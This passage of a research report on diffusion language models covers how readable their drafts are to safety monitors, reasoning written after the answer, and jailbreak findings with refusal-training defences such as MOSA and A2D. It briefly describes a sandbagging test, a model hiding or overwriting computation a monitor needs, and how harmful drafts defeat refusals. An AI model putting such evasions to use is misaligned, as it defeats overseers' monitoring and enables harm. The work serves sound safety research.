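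The remaining tokens also have to make sense to a reader. Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used all 48 steps for each canvas. They then compared the kept tokens with the finished text. A token counted as a recognizable guess in any of four cases:

- It was the final token at that position.
- It was the final token at a position up to ten places away.
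- Its embedding was among the 50 nearest to that of the final token.
- Its embedding was among the 50 nearest to that of a final token nearby.

With the 3 percent cutoff, more than 85 percent of the kept tokens fell into one of these categories, even in the first steps. When the top eight tokens were kept instead, many fell into none of them, particularly in late steps, when the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 3 percent cutoff therefore gives the stronger result, because it preserves performance and leaves mostly recognizable tokens.

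The categories are broad enough that a comma or a common word will often match something within ten positions by chance. A token outside all four categories may still be readable. In a summary of the work, Engels, McDougall and colleagues suggest that some may be guesses at another wording or understandable intermediate results.

The classification also shows only what the states contain, not how the model got from one to the next. If a draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", a reader can see the new guess but not what caused it. Engels and colleagues call their argument for the lower depth "not airtight" and warn that a reader could mistake deceptive or opaque reasoning for something harmless. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same in separate tests of monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes.

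Reading the vectors takes much more work than reading a chain of thought. For a finished text of 256 tokens, there are eight tokens to read at each position, which makes 2,048 per step and about 25,000 over 12 steps. The 3 percent cutoff leaves far fewer once the model is confident. Engels and colleagues didn't build a monitor that uses this information, and they expect such a monitor would take more compute to run.

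### Why stricter cuts hurt performance

The drop in scores under stricter cuts could mean that the model needs more candidates than a reader can easily follow. In August 2026, the researchers who tried Gemma 4's probes and steering vectors on DiffusionGemma also repeated this experiment. The cuts often made the model repeat one token and never reach an answer. A gentler sampler largely prevented this. It used up to 96 steps instead of 48, temperatures from 1.0 down to 0.5 instead of 0.8 down to 0.4, and an entropy budget of 0.02 instead of 0.1. With these settings, the model performed well even when the vectors kept only the most likely token at each position.

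Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the sampler, combined with vectors unlike those the model encountered in training. The extra candidates may still be useful under the normal settings. The gentler sampler accepts fewer tokens at once and can take twice as many steps, so the model may use the canvas to carry some of the information that the vectors would otherwise carry. That would make monitoring easier, but generation would be slower.

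### Calculating with several candidates at once

The August study also looked for tasks in which the vectors do more than record uncertainty. In one, the prompt asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter from A to W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model consistently chose G and J. Partway through denoising, the researchers added some probability to H at the first position but kept G as the most likely letter. One step later, the probability of K had risen at the second position and that of J had fallen, so the model had applied the three-letter shift to H even though H wasn't its leading choice.

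The researchers then added several letters at once. The probabilities of all the matching answers rose together more often than chance would predict, so the model can calculate with several candidates in parallel. An autoregressive model can't do this by passing on a single written letter. However, the effect may be limited to simple operations, such as shifting a letter by three places. If the network represents letters as points on a circle, this shift is a rotation, and rotating a mixture of letters automatically rotates each of them. The researchers found no significant effect when the task was to multiply by three or take an absolute value.

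Since the researchers had inserted the extra letters themselves, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this ability on its own. To test whether it does, they asked it for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words read the same in both directions. The model's most likely text was at first "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't a palindrome, and later changed to "All for one and one for all", which is. The probability of the second sentence started near zero and grew over several steps before the change. Removing its words from the vectors partway through could prevent the switch, so the model was using a candidate that didn't yet appear in its most likely text.

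In both cases, the vectors held ordinary letters or words that a reader could recognize, and the study found no unreadable calculation. But the palindrome shows that a monitor with the 3 percent cutoff can't detect a candidate that starts near zero until its probability has grown past the cutoff. If it checked every step, such a monitor would probably still detect the second sentence before it replaced the first. A monitor that read only the most likely tokens would miss the second sentence until then.

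### Continuous models and other designs

These results may depend on details of DiffusionGemma. Its vectors are always weighted averages of token embeddings, so each translates directly into token probabilities. Its joint training for reward and speed also lowered the entropy of its predictions. When one token has nearly all the probability, the vector is almost exactly that token's embedding and can carry little other information. Training for accuracy alone might allow the vectors to carry more.

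Continuous text diffusion has no token draft. In Sigma, the states between steps are noisy embeddings, and the most accurate setting uses 256 steps for a block of 32 tokens. If those states are unreadable, the hidden path is 256 passes long, compared with about 12 for a whole canvas in DiffusionGemma. However, Sigma's embeddings have only 16 numbers each, which limits what each position can carry, and the network still outputs token probabilities at every step. Researchers could repeat the top-token test on Sigma by building each predicted vector from only a few tokens, but they can't predict the result from DiffusionGemma's scores.

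Other models pass on vectors that don't translate directly into tokens. *DiLaDiff* (2026) generates text with the help of a continuous code, and its self-conditioning passes on the predicted code. During training it blocks gradients through this prediction, which meets one of Redwood's conditions, but the code still isn't text.

*Uni-LaDiR* (2026) goes further by replacing the written chain of thought with blocks of vectors. During training, the model learns to compress a teacher's reasoning steps into blocks that are useful for later reasoning and the final answer, and that are predictable from the context. When solving a new problem, the model denoises one block after another, each conditioned on the blocks before it, and then produces the answer. With five blocks and ten denoising steps per block, for example, the hidden path would be 50 passes long. DiffusionGemma writes finished tokens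 between canvases, but Uni-LaDiR's finished blocks are still vectors. The top-token test doesn't apply directly because there are no token probabilities to cut. Researchers would first need a way to translate the blocks, such as a decoder trained on the teacher's text.

A model can also do hidden computation within a single denoising step. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) describes an image generator that repeatedly updates a tentative answer and a separate reasoning vector, which is never turned into an image, before it produces the next draft. With two rounds of three answer updates, and six vector updates before each answer update, the same network would run 42 times within one step. Someone who inspected every partly denoised image would see none of these intermediate states. Redwood considers hidden depth less worrying in image generators because they aren't trained for general reasoning.

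Heavy training on outcomes could make the vectors harder to read even if the architecture stays the same. Correct answers earn the same reward whether the vectors contain recognizable guesses or a private code, so training can reinforce the code if it helps. Engels and colleagues give this kind of training as one reason their findings might not hold for future models. Training on outcomes can also encourage a code in autoregressive chains of thought, but there the model has to express it in the tokens it writes. Vectors have more capacity than tokens, and gradients can adjust them directly if the developer doesn't block the path between steps.

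Repeating the top-token test after each round of training would catch some of these changes. If a model came to depend on unlikely tokens, the 3 percent cutoff would lower its scores. Redwood, however, doubts that reading a model's internal states can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expects the approach to become less effective as models grow.

### What fewer steps change

If the states between steps are unreadable, cutting steps for speed also reduces hidden computation, because each step removed shortens the longest hidden path by one pass. If the states are readable, the longest hidden path is already a single step, so cutting steps mainly leaves fewer intermediate states to inspect. A switch like the one in the palindrome example might take several visible steps in a slow run but happen between two drafts in a fast one.

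A model that fills a canvas in one step is about as deep as an ordinary autoregressive pass, but it leaves no intermediate draft. Any reasoning in the canvas would appear at the same time as the answer, so the answer couldn't depend on the written reasoning. More steps produce more drafts for an observer to inspect, but they also allow more hidden computation if the model passes unreadable vectors between steps.

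Fine-tuning can also change the number of steps. In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, fine-tuning on Sudoku cut the average from about 41 steps to 11 and raised accuracy from 0 to 84 percent. Fine-tuning on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, raised the average from 18 steps to 32, with little change in accuracy. A figure for opaque serial depth based on the released model's usual 12 to 16 steps can therefore be wrong for a fine-tuned copy, but the 48-step bound still applies if the copy keeps the same architecture and step limit.

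Even with unreadable vectors, DiffusionGemma does much less consecutive computation than Gemma 4. In Google's tests, it needed less than 5 percent as many passes through the network. But most of Gemma 4's passes each produce a token that can be read. DiffusionGemma makes about a dozen passes per canvas and leaves only the finished text, unless the developer also saves the drafts and the token probabilities used to compute the vectors.

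## Reasoning out of order and what a monitor can see

Even if every draft is readable, an observer may not be able to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues call the ability to do so algorithmic transparency and consider it harder to achieve for DiffusionGemma than for an autoregressive model.

When an autoregressive model writes 256 tokens, each token can influence only the tokens after it, so there are 32,640 possible influences. In DiffusionGemma, every position in one draft can influence every position in the next, so there are 65,536 possible influences between one draft and the next, or about 720,000 over a canvas that takes 12 steps. They run in both directions, and the finished text doesn't show which ones mattered. A sentence that reads like the reason for an answer may have settled before the answer, after it or in the same step.

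### How DiffusionGemma assembles a canvas

Engels and colleagues followed individual canvases step by step to see how the model uses this freedom. In one, they asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, the model was nearly certain that every position beyond 55 would contain padding, the filler that follows the end of a text. It hadn't yet decided on most of the words, but the finished answer had 50 tokens. The padding probabilities also give an estimate of the length:

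expected length = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that position i contains padding. If four positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.3 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate from the first step tracked the final length closely, and two steps later it was almost exact.

In another example, the model had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. At step 3, its predictions were split between two versions of the text, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit shifts everything after it by one position, so the predictions for the later words were a mixture of two sentences. By step 4, the predictions had settled on a single-digit answer, most likely 9, which is the count if 400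 itself is included. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to the correct 8.

The drafts suggest that the reasoning produced the correction, but someone who saw only the finished text, where the answer comes before the explanation, might take the explanation for an afterthought. Such corrections don't always happen. Engels and colleagues also saw the model lock in an early answer before its reasoning had settled, often when a different answer would have shifted the surrounding text.

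The two versions of the squares answer differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues looked for cases where the model held two full sequences with quite different meanings, but found no convincing evidence of any. The palindrome from the August 2026 study comes closer to such a case, because the probability of a second sentence grew while the first was still the leading candidate.

When writing code, the model often starts with the overall structure and fills in the details later. When asked for a Python function that finds a particular stretch of a list, it first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code, then the main loop. It then filled in the variables and comments that appear above the loop. The model wrote these comments to fit code it had already chosen, though a reader may take them for a plan that guided the code.

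In the last case, the finished text leaves out part of the calculation. The model had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. It needed the 3 in a term such as 13 to compute later terms, but the 3 could not appear in the answer. In successful runs, DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3, computed the later terms, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had stabilized. Sometimes "Gold" never rose above second or third place among the candidates, and the 3 remained.

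An autoregressive model that answered directly would have to keep the 3 in its activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do the task without a chain of thought, where a monitor could normally read the plain numbers. DiffusionGemma did the equivalent work on the canvas and then overwrote it. This was harmless here because the prompt asked for it, but a model could in principle overwrite a step that a monitor needs to see.

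These are selected examples, and Engels and colleagues leave open how often each behaviour occurs and what triggers it.

### The order in which tokens settle

*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured the order on a larger scale. They built a set of 686 prompts in six categories and recorded when DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepted a token at each position. The main figures come from 600 outputs, with 20 prompts per category and five outputs per prompt. The paper describes DiffusionGemma as a masked model, but according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* it uses random-token noise, so an accepted token can still change later.

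Kendall's τ measures the order in which the model accepts tokens. It is 1 if the order is strictly left to right, 0 if order and position are unrelated, and −1 if the order is strictly right to left.

| Type of prompt | τ | Tokens per call of the sampler | Share of token pairs accepted in the same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
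| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma has a partial left-to-right bias, except with structured data, where it has almost no preferred order. For the mathematics prompts, the figures imply that the left token of a pair came first about 58 percent of the time and the right one about 14 percent, with the rest tied. The sampler accepts roughly 13 to 26 tokens per call for mathematics, code and open-ended requests, so much of the order is undefined.

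The bias is stronger over longer stretches. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the mathematics answers into blocks and compared when each block began to settle, τ was 0.59 for blocks of 4 tokens and 0.91 for blocks of 64. An observer can therefore tell roughly which part of a long passage began to settle first, but often can't tell which of two neighbouring words did.

Padding can badly distort such measurements. Including it lowered τ to about −0.9, because the end of the canvas fills first, as in the photosynthesis example. In 380 of the 600 outputs, the sampler returned at least one accepted position to noise. Asaria and colleagues obtained similar values of τ from the other 220, so these reversals don't explain the partial order.

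The order in which tokens settle also depends on the task. The August study compared science questions, poems and a task that required reasoning in reverse order. Tokens tended to settle in the task's logical order, though some left-to-right bias remained, possibly inherited from Gemma 4. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that order in masked models varies with the task and the stage of reasoning. On Sudoku, the models tended to fill the easier blanks first.

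### Monitoring the finished text

A monitor doesn't necessarily need to know how the model assembled a text. It may be enough that the finished reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Engels and colleagues tested this with evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, which come in three types:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model's answer changes in response, the monitor should be able to tell from the text that the hint had an effect.
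- Process tests use problems that can be solved only in certain ways, such as with a particular theorem. The monitor looks for evidence of one of them.
- Outcome-property tests put the model in a situation where a certain result gives away what it did. In one, the model has to answer questions about a chart that the researchers have removed, and the monitor checks whether it lies about having completed the task.

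DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every test, and neither model lets developers set its reasoning length to match the other's. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, so the shorter reasoning should, if anything, have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores.

However, only six of the 12 datasets allowed a comparison. In five intervention tests, at least one of the models barely responded to the change in the prompt, so the monitor had too little to detect. One of these tested whether a model deliberately gives wrong answers when threatened with deletion for showing dangerous knowledge. The missing-chart test was also unusable, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The six usable datasets cover hints, a user's opinion about who is in the wrong, and the use of known theorems, so they provide little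 evidence about deliberate deception.

The answers also ran over many canvases. Because DiffusionGemma is autoregressive between canvases, most of the reasoning reached the monitor in the order the model produced it. A test confined to 256 tokens could give a different result, and Engels and colleagues list this as an open problem. This problem would matter more if future models had canvases large enough to hold a whole chain of thought.

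### Answers that come before their reasoning

A model can also choose an answer first and then write reasoning that fits it. Such reasoning tells a monitor little about why the model chose the answer. The August study tested how often this happens in DiffusionGemma, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, counting problems, hard arithmetic, and problems with several dependent steps. It measured three things for each problem:

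- difficulty, as rated by three language models that saw only the problem and its correct answer
- settling time, the step after which the answer stopped changing, taking the median of five runs
- dependence on the reasoning, measured by replacing part of it with random tokens, holding these fixed at every step, and counting how often the answer changed compared with runs that kept the original reasoning

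On easy problems, the answer tended to settle before the reasoning, and damaging the reasoning usually didn't change it. On hard problems, the answer stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled, and damaging the reasoning often changed it. This is reassuring for monitoring because misbehaviour that requires hard reasoning should depend on text that a monitor can read. But the evidence is a correlation over a small set of puzzles, none of which gave the model a reason to hide anything.

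Autoregressive models show much the same pattern. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in *Reasoning Theater*. They stopped the chain of thought at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe on the activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the start, long before it was evident in the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three improved gradually as the reasoning went on, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

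How much the written steps matter also varies by model. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models. Removing a step changed the answer 74 to 88 percent of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, and 54 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro on grade-school mathematics.

Reasoning written after the fact therefore doesn't come from denoising, but denoising does change where the early answer can be found. In a diffusion model the answer may already be on the canvas, while in an autoregressive model it exists only in the activations, and researchers need a probe or an extra run to detect it.

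### Early answers in masked models

A plain masked model also cannot revise an answer it fills in early. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, counted a response as answer-first if the model filled in the answer before it had filled in half of the reasoning that appears above it. On grade-school mathematics, 16 percent of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which is meant to encourage reasoning before the answer, raised the share to 24.5 percent.

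The researchers also tried a sampler that could fill only positions within 16 tokens of the first remaining mask, which made the model write nearly from left to right. The table gives results for MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| | Canvas length | Typical share of reasoning filled in after the answer | Accuracy gain from near left-to-right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 80% | 9.3 points |
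| | 512 | 77% | 8.1 |
| | 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 256 | 84% | 13.0 |
| | 512 | 80% | 6.9 |
| | 1,024 | 6% | 4.9 |
| Dream-7B | 256 | 2% | 3.2 |
| | 512 | 2% | 2.4 |
| | 1,024 | 1% | 5.3 |

Dream usually reasons before it answers, possibly because of its autoregressive origins, but this order depends on the format. When Yeom and colleagues reserved one position for a multiple-choice answer, Dream filled it almost immediately. Delaying the answer until about halfway through denoising raised accuracy to 69.7 percent, compared with 55.8 percent when they delayed an equally early reasoning token instead. LLaDA-8B gained only 2.5 points from the same change.

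Difficulty affects masked models as it does DiffusionGemma. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA arithmetic problems of four difficulty levels and asked for the answer first. LLaDA's usual sampler starts with the positions where the model is most confident, so it filled in uncertain answers later. In runs of 256 steps, the answer was complete after about 10 steps for simple sums and 203 for the hardest formulas.

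This delay makes the requested order matter less. When the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 69 to 57 percent, while the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 92 to 29 percent. A late answer can still be poorly reasoned, however, and LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems.

The model's leading guess can also be right well before the sampler fills in the answer. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) tracked LLaDA's most likely token at every position on grade-school math problems. Answer tokens changed less often than reasoning tokens and tended to stabilize earlier. A record of only the filled-in tokens would therefore show some answers later than the model settled on them.

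The clearest evidence that a model can reason after it answers comes from fact-checking. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave LLaDA-8B a claim and the relevant evidence, and asked for a verdict and a short justification. The model chose the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. When Devasier forced the model to keep a wrong verdict, 44 percent of the justifications supported the right one instead, and the other 56 percent defended the wrong one, mostly with faulty logic or invented facts.

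The model normally fills in its verdict before there is a justification to use, but the verdict does depend on the justification if one is already present. When Devasier supplied these flawed justifications and let the model fill in only the verdict, accuracy was 57.3 percent, compared with 97.1 percent for justifications written by people.

Making the model reason before answering lowered its fact-checking accuracy from 86.2 to 71.9 percent, whereas Yeom and colleagues found the opposite effect in mathematics. The tasks probably explain the difference. A mathematics answer depends on intermediate results, while the fact-checking prompt already contained the evidence, and errors in the justification could overturn a correct first judgement. Forcing a model to reason first may therefore make its reasoning more relevant to the answer without improving the answer.

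Yeom and colleagues also warn against treating an early answer as a guess, because the model may have worked it out internally over several steps before any readable reasoning appeared. Even then, a monitor would see neither the calculation nor a truthful account of it.

### What a monitor gains from the drafts

The drafts can help a monitor judge how far to trust an explanation. If the answer settled several steps before the reasoning, the monitor should treat the reasoning as a possible after-the-fact justification. To save storage, a developer could record only the last step at which each token changed, which takes 256 small numbers per canvas, and keep the full drafts only for suspicious cases. Full drafts would also preserve discarded content, such as the 3 behind "Gold" or the first answer of 9.

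The sampler's confidence can help identify wrong answers on some tasks. Asaria and colleagues compared the average entropy of accepted tokens in correct and incorrect answers. On grade-school mathematics, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75 percent of the time. Every answer in the lowest-entropy third was correct, compared with 62 percent in the highest-entropy third. On factual questions, entropy was no better than chance at identifying errors.

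The order in which the reasoning and the answer settle doesn't prove that one caused the other. When both settle in the same step, the drafts don't show which came first. Even if the reasoning settled earlier, the model may not have used it. Replacing the reasoning with random tokens, as in the August study, is a more direct test, but it requires generating the answer again, so developers would probably run it only on a sample of outputs. The drafts are most informative when the reasoning and the answer share a canvas, but in a long response, most of the reasoning is fixed before the model starts on the canvas that contains the answer.

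No published study appears to have measured whether a monitor catches more misbehaviour when it sees the drafts as well as the finished text. Engels and colleagues suggest that access to the drafts could make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones. They also propose fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising and leave that reasoning out of its final answer. Researchers could then give one monitor the drafts and another only the finished text, and compare how often each detects the hidden reasoning.

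## Refusing harmful requests when text is not written in order

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past this training. Its attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests for which a judge, usually another language model, rates the response as harmful. In an autoregressive model, refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of the response, and the later tokens follow from them. A diffusion model may fill in those first tokens early, late or at the same time as the others, so a refusal at the start of the response can come too late to influence the rest.

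### Why refusal training acts on the opening

Suppose that before safety training, a model opens its response to a harmful request with "I'm sorry" 2 percent of the time. After that opening it goes on to refuse 90 percent of the time, because apologies in its training text usually lead to refusals. The training loss for a refusal is the negative logarithm of its probability:

−log 0.02 − log 0.9 = 3.91 + 0.11

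The opening of an answer accounts for 97 percent of the loss, so training mostly changes the opening. Typical training data also contains few answers that begin to comply and then stop, so the model is rarely trained to refuse partway through an answer.

Qi and colleagues called this shallow alignment in a 2025 study of autoregressive models. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) adapted their measurement to LLaDA. They took harmful answers written by the base model, which has had no safety training, and revealed them one token at a time. At each step they computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models' predictions for the next token. The divergence was large in the first steps and then fell quickly, whether they revealed the tokens left to right, by confidence or at random.

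With a random order, an early step can fill any position, so the decline can't depend on position alone. It may depend on the number of steps or on how much of the harmful answer the draft already contains. This test can't separate the two because they grow together. Either way, safety training can fail when a partial draft already contains harmful text.

### Early steps and early positions

Both the denoising step and the token position matter for refusal. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined when and where LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B predict "sorry" and "can't" in response to harmful prompts. These words most often became the top prediction within the first 8 percent of denoising steps and the first 2 to 8 percent of positions.

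To separate the two, the researchers put a short refusal at different positions in an otherwise masked 128-token response before denoising began. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses from the base models.

| Position of the refusal | LLaDA-8B base | Dream-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal inserted | 86 | 66 |
| Start of the response | 8 | 11 |
| One-eighth of the way | 17 | 25 |
| One-quarter | 35 | 36 |
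| Halfway | 35 | 49 |
| Three-quarters | 42 | 60 |

A refusal placed three-quarters of the way through the response still halved LLaDA's rate of harmful responses, though it did little for Dream. In an autoregressive model, a refusal at that point could not have affected the text before it. The strong effect of a refusal at the start also supports the shallow-alignment explanation, because even models without safety training usually continue a refusal once they have its opening.

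In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) forced LLaDA's first word to be "Sorry" at different points in a 64-step run. The earlier they did this, the fewer jailbreaks succeeded. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test and found that fixing a refusal word had little effect on the base models after about step 8. However, they intervened only in runs where a refusal word was the top prediction at that step, so the effect may have faded partly because fewer runs qualified.

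Unsafe runs often contain signs of a refusal that never appears in the text. In 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a refusal word was the leading candidate at some early position during denoising, but the sampler filled in a refusal word only 4 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent in safe responses. A refusal word stayed the leading candidate for an average of 21 consecutive steps in safe responses and 7 in unsafe ones.

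The figure of 98 percent may be too high. The researchers generated each model's list of refusal words automatically, and Dream's list includes "really" and "information". They removed words that were also common in harmless responses, but the harmless prompts were programming problems, and responses to those would rarely contain such words. The difference in how often the sampler filled in a refusal word is harder to attribute to flaws in the word list.

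### Does denoising filter out harmful content?

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that denoising itself protects against jailbreaks. It defines a distance between the drafts at a given step and a region of safe outputs, and assumes that each step reduces this distance. For example, if every step cut the distance by 10 percent, about 12 percent would remain after 20 steps. Under this assumption, later steps could correct harmful content that entered the draft early. The paper uses this to explain why diffusion models resist many attacks designed for autoregressive models.

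The paper assumes that the distance shrinks, based on an analogy with the thermodynamics behind diffusion models. Its measurements fit the assumption for some attacks, but for one existing attack the distance stayed high throughout denoising. The comparison with autoregressive models uses GPT-4o, which differs from the diffusion models in size, training data and safety training as well as in how it generates text. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* also reports that the researchers got past the protection, even in Gemini Diffusion, a proprietary Google model.

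Li and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a plain masked model, later steps can add a refusal around a harmful phrase but can't remove the phrase, so harmful content can reinforce itself.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if denoising only makes a text consistent with itself and with what the model learned in training. When a safety-trained model starts from a blank canvas, refusal words tend to appear early, and the rest of the text then fits them. When the draft already contains harmful text, the same process fits the rest to that text, which works against safety. The base models support this reading. LLaDA's base version gave unsafe responses to 86 percent of harmful requests, so denoising doesn't make text safer without safety training.

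Diffusion language models also don't resist older attacks consistently. Li and colleagues found that one set of previously optimized prompts never succeeded against LLaDA or Dream, but prompts optimized for one model often fail on another, whatever its architecture. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) tested eight existing attacks on LLaDA, and each succeeded between 64 and 80 percent of the time.

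### Separating the sampler from the weights

Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, compared refusals under autoregressive and diffusion sampling. They conclude that the sampling strategy plays a central role in safety, separate from the role of the model's learned representations. They also tracked an internal refusal signal from step to step. In some harmful responses, this signal shows an incomplete internal recovery that is not visible in the text. A jailbreak detector built on the signal also worked on attacks it had not encountered, and added less than a hundredth of the computation that existing defences need.

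Other experiments change only the sampler and keep the weights fixed. Li and colleagues found that, under jailbreak prompts, one of LLaDA's deep layers gave high probabilities to both refusal words and compliant words, at different positions. If the compliant word has a slightly higher probability, the usual confidence-based rule keeps it every time, and the refusal may never appear in the output. The researchers therefore tried choosing at random which predictions to keep.

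| | LLaDA-8B, most confident | LLaDA-8B, random | Dream-7B, most confident | Dream-7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of collected jailbreak prompts | 24.0 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Success of an attack made for masked diffusion models | 98.7 | 96.0 | 99.2 | 79.2 |
| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.7 | 63.9 | 77.5 | 70.6 |

Random selection made both models somewhat safer, but LLaDA's mathematics score fell 11 points while its safety improved by about 3 points. The introduction to the same paper gives a larger effect for the jailbreak prompts, about 10.3 percent.

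Jeung and colleagues tested five filling orders against three attacks. For any one attack, LLaDA's attack success rate varied by less than 8 percentage points between orders. Two of the attacks almost never succeeded on Dream when it wrote from right to left, but only because it produced mostly end-of-text tokens. Retraining the weights had a much larger effect, lowering LLaDA's average attack success rate from 72 to 10 percent under the usual rule. These results suggest that changing the filling order is a weak defence. They are consistent with Rahimi and colleagues' findings, because diffusion and autoregressive sampling differ far more than two filling orders do.

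### Putting the refusal in the middle

The first training method moves the refusal from the opening of the response to the middle. Xie and colleagues found that the middle of LLaDA's responses mattered more for safety than the opening, and that an attacker who controls only the prompt has little influence over the middle because LLaDA tends to write from left to right in practice. When they optimized prompts to force particular words into the response, they succeeded 33 percent of the time at the opening and 2 percent at the thirtieth token.

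Their method, middle-token safety alignment (MOSA), trains the model to place a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. For each harmful question, it picks one refusal sentence and one harmful continuation, and computes

reward = max log p(refusal) − max log p(harmful continuation)

Each maximum is over all the positions in this window where the sentence could start, so the refusal only has to be likely at one position, while the harmful sentence has to be unlikely at all of them. Each refusal ends with an end-of-text token, which limits the length of the response even if it begins by complying. Training also includes a KL penalty.

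Training with MOSA on 3,000 harmful questions took 12 minutes on two A100 processors. It lowered the average success rate of eight attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 73 to 7 percent. The same training aimed at the opening of the response lowered it only to 30 percent. With MOSA, mathematics accuracy fell from 69.8 to 68.3 percent, and the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 32.8 to 30.4. MOSA was weaker against attacks that disguise the purpose of a request, which the researchers attribute to a lack of such examples in the training data.

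In tests on LLaDA and Dream, Wang and colleagues found that inserted text affected safety most at the beginning of the response rather than the middle. They used the same phrase at every position. Xie and colleagues used different sets of phrases for the beginning and the middle, so some of the effect they attribute to position may come from the wording. The two groups also used different judges. MOSA's second premise depends on the sampler, because a model that fills in the response in another order could finish the middle first.

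### Refusing at any position and any step

A2D, the method of Jeung and colleagues, doesn't assign the refusal a fixed place. Training uses pairs of harmful prompts and harmful answers. For each pair, it masks a random share of the answer, from almost none to all of it, and trains the model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position:

loss = −average of log p(end of text | prompt, partly masked answer)

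On safe answers, including refusals of harmful prompts, the model is trained as usual to restore the original tokens. Training masks a varying share of tokens at random positions, so the model is trained to stop at every stage of denoising and everywhere in the text. The method needs no reward model.

The end-of-text token works well as a refusal signal because models already produce it often as padding. Using a common word such as "the" instead lowered LLaDA's MMLU score from 63.2 to 55.7.

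The researchers applied A2D to three models that already had safety training, using 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers. The table compares A2D with three other kinds of additional training and gives the average success rate over plain harmful requests and four attacks.

| Additional training | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
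| Refusals of harmful prompts | 51.6 | 49.8 | 36.4 |
| Safe answers only | 58.4 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| Preferences between answers (VRPO) | 21.7 | 48.5 | 22.9 |
| A2D | 7.1 | 9.0 | 2.8 |

More training on ordinary refusals isn't enough. Even when most of a harmful answer was already in place, attacks succeeded close to 0 percent of the time on all three models after A2D training. On Dream, every other kind of training left the success rate above 60 percent.

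A2D's scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming were all within two points of the best alternative's. The alternatives were also fine-tuned, so these comparisons don't measure any loss in scores relative to the original models. The A2D models refused none of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The developer can also monitor the probability of the end-of-text token and stop generation at once if it exceeds 0.9 at the first masked position in the first step. This made refusals six times as fast and wrongly rejected 1.6 percent of the XSTest prompts. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast but wrongly rejected more prompts. However, a response that simply ends gives the user no explanation and may break off mid-sentence.

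### Learning to recover from a contaminated draft

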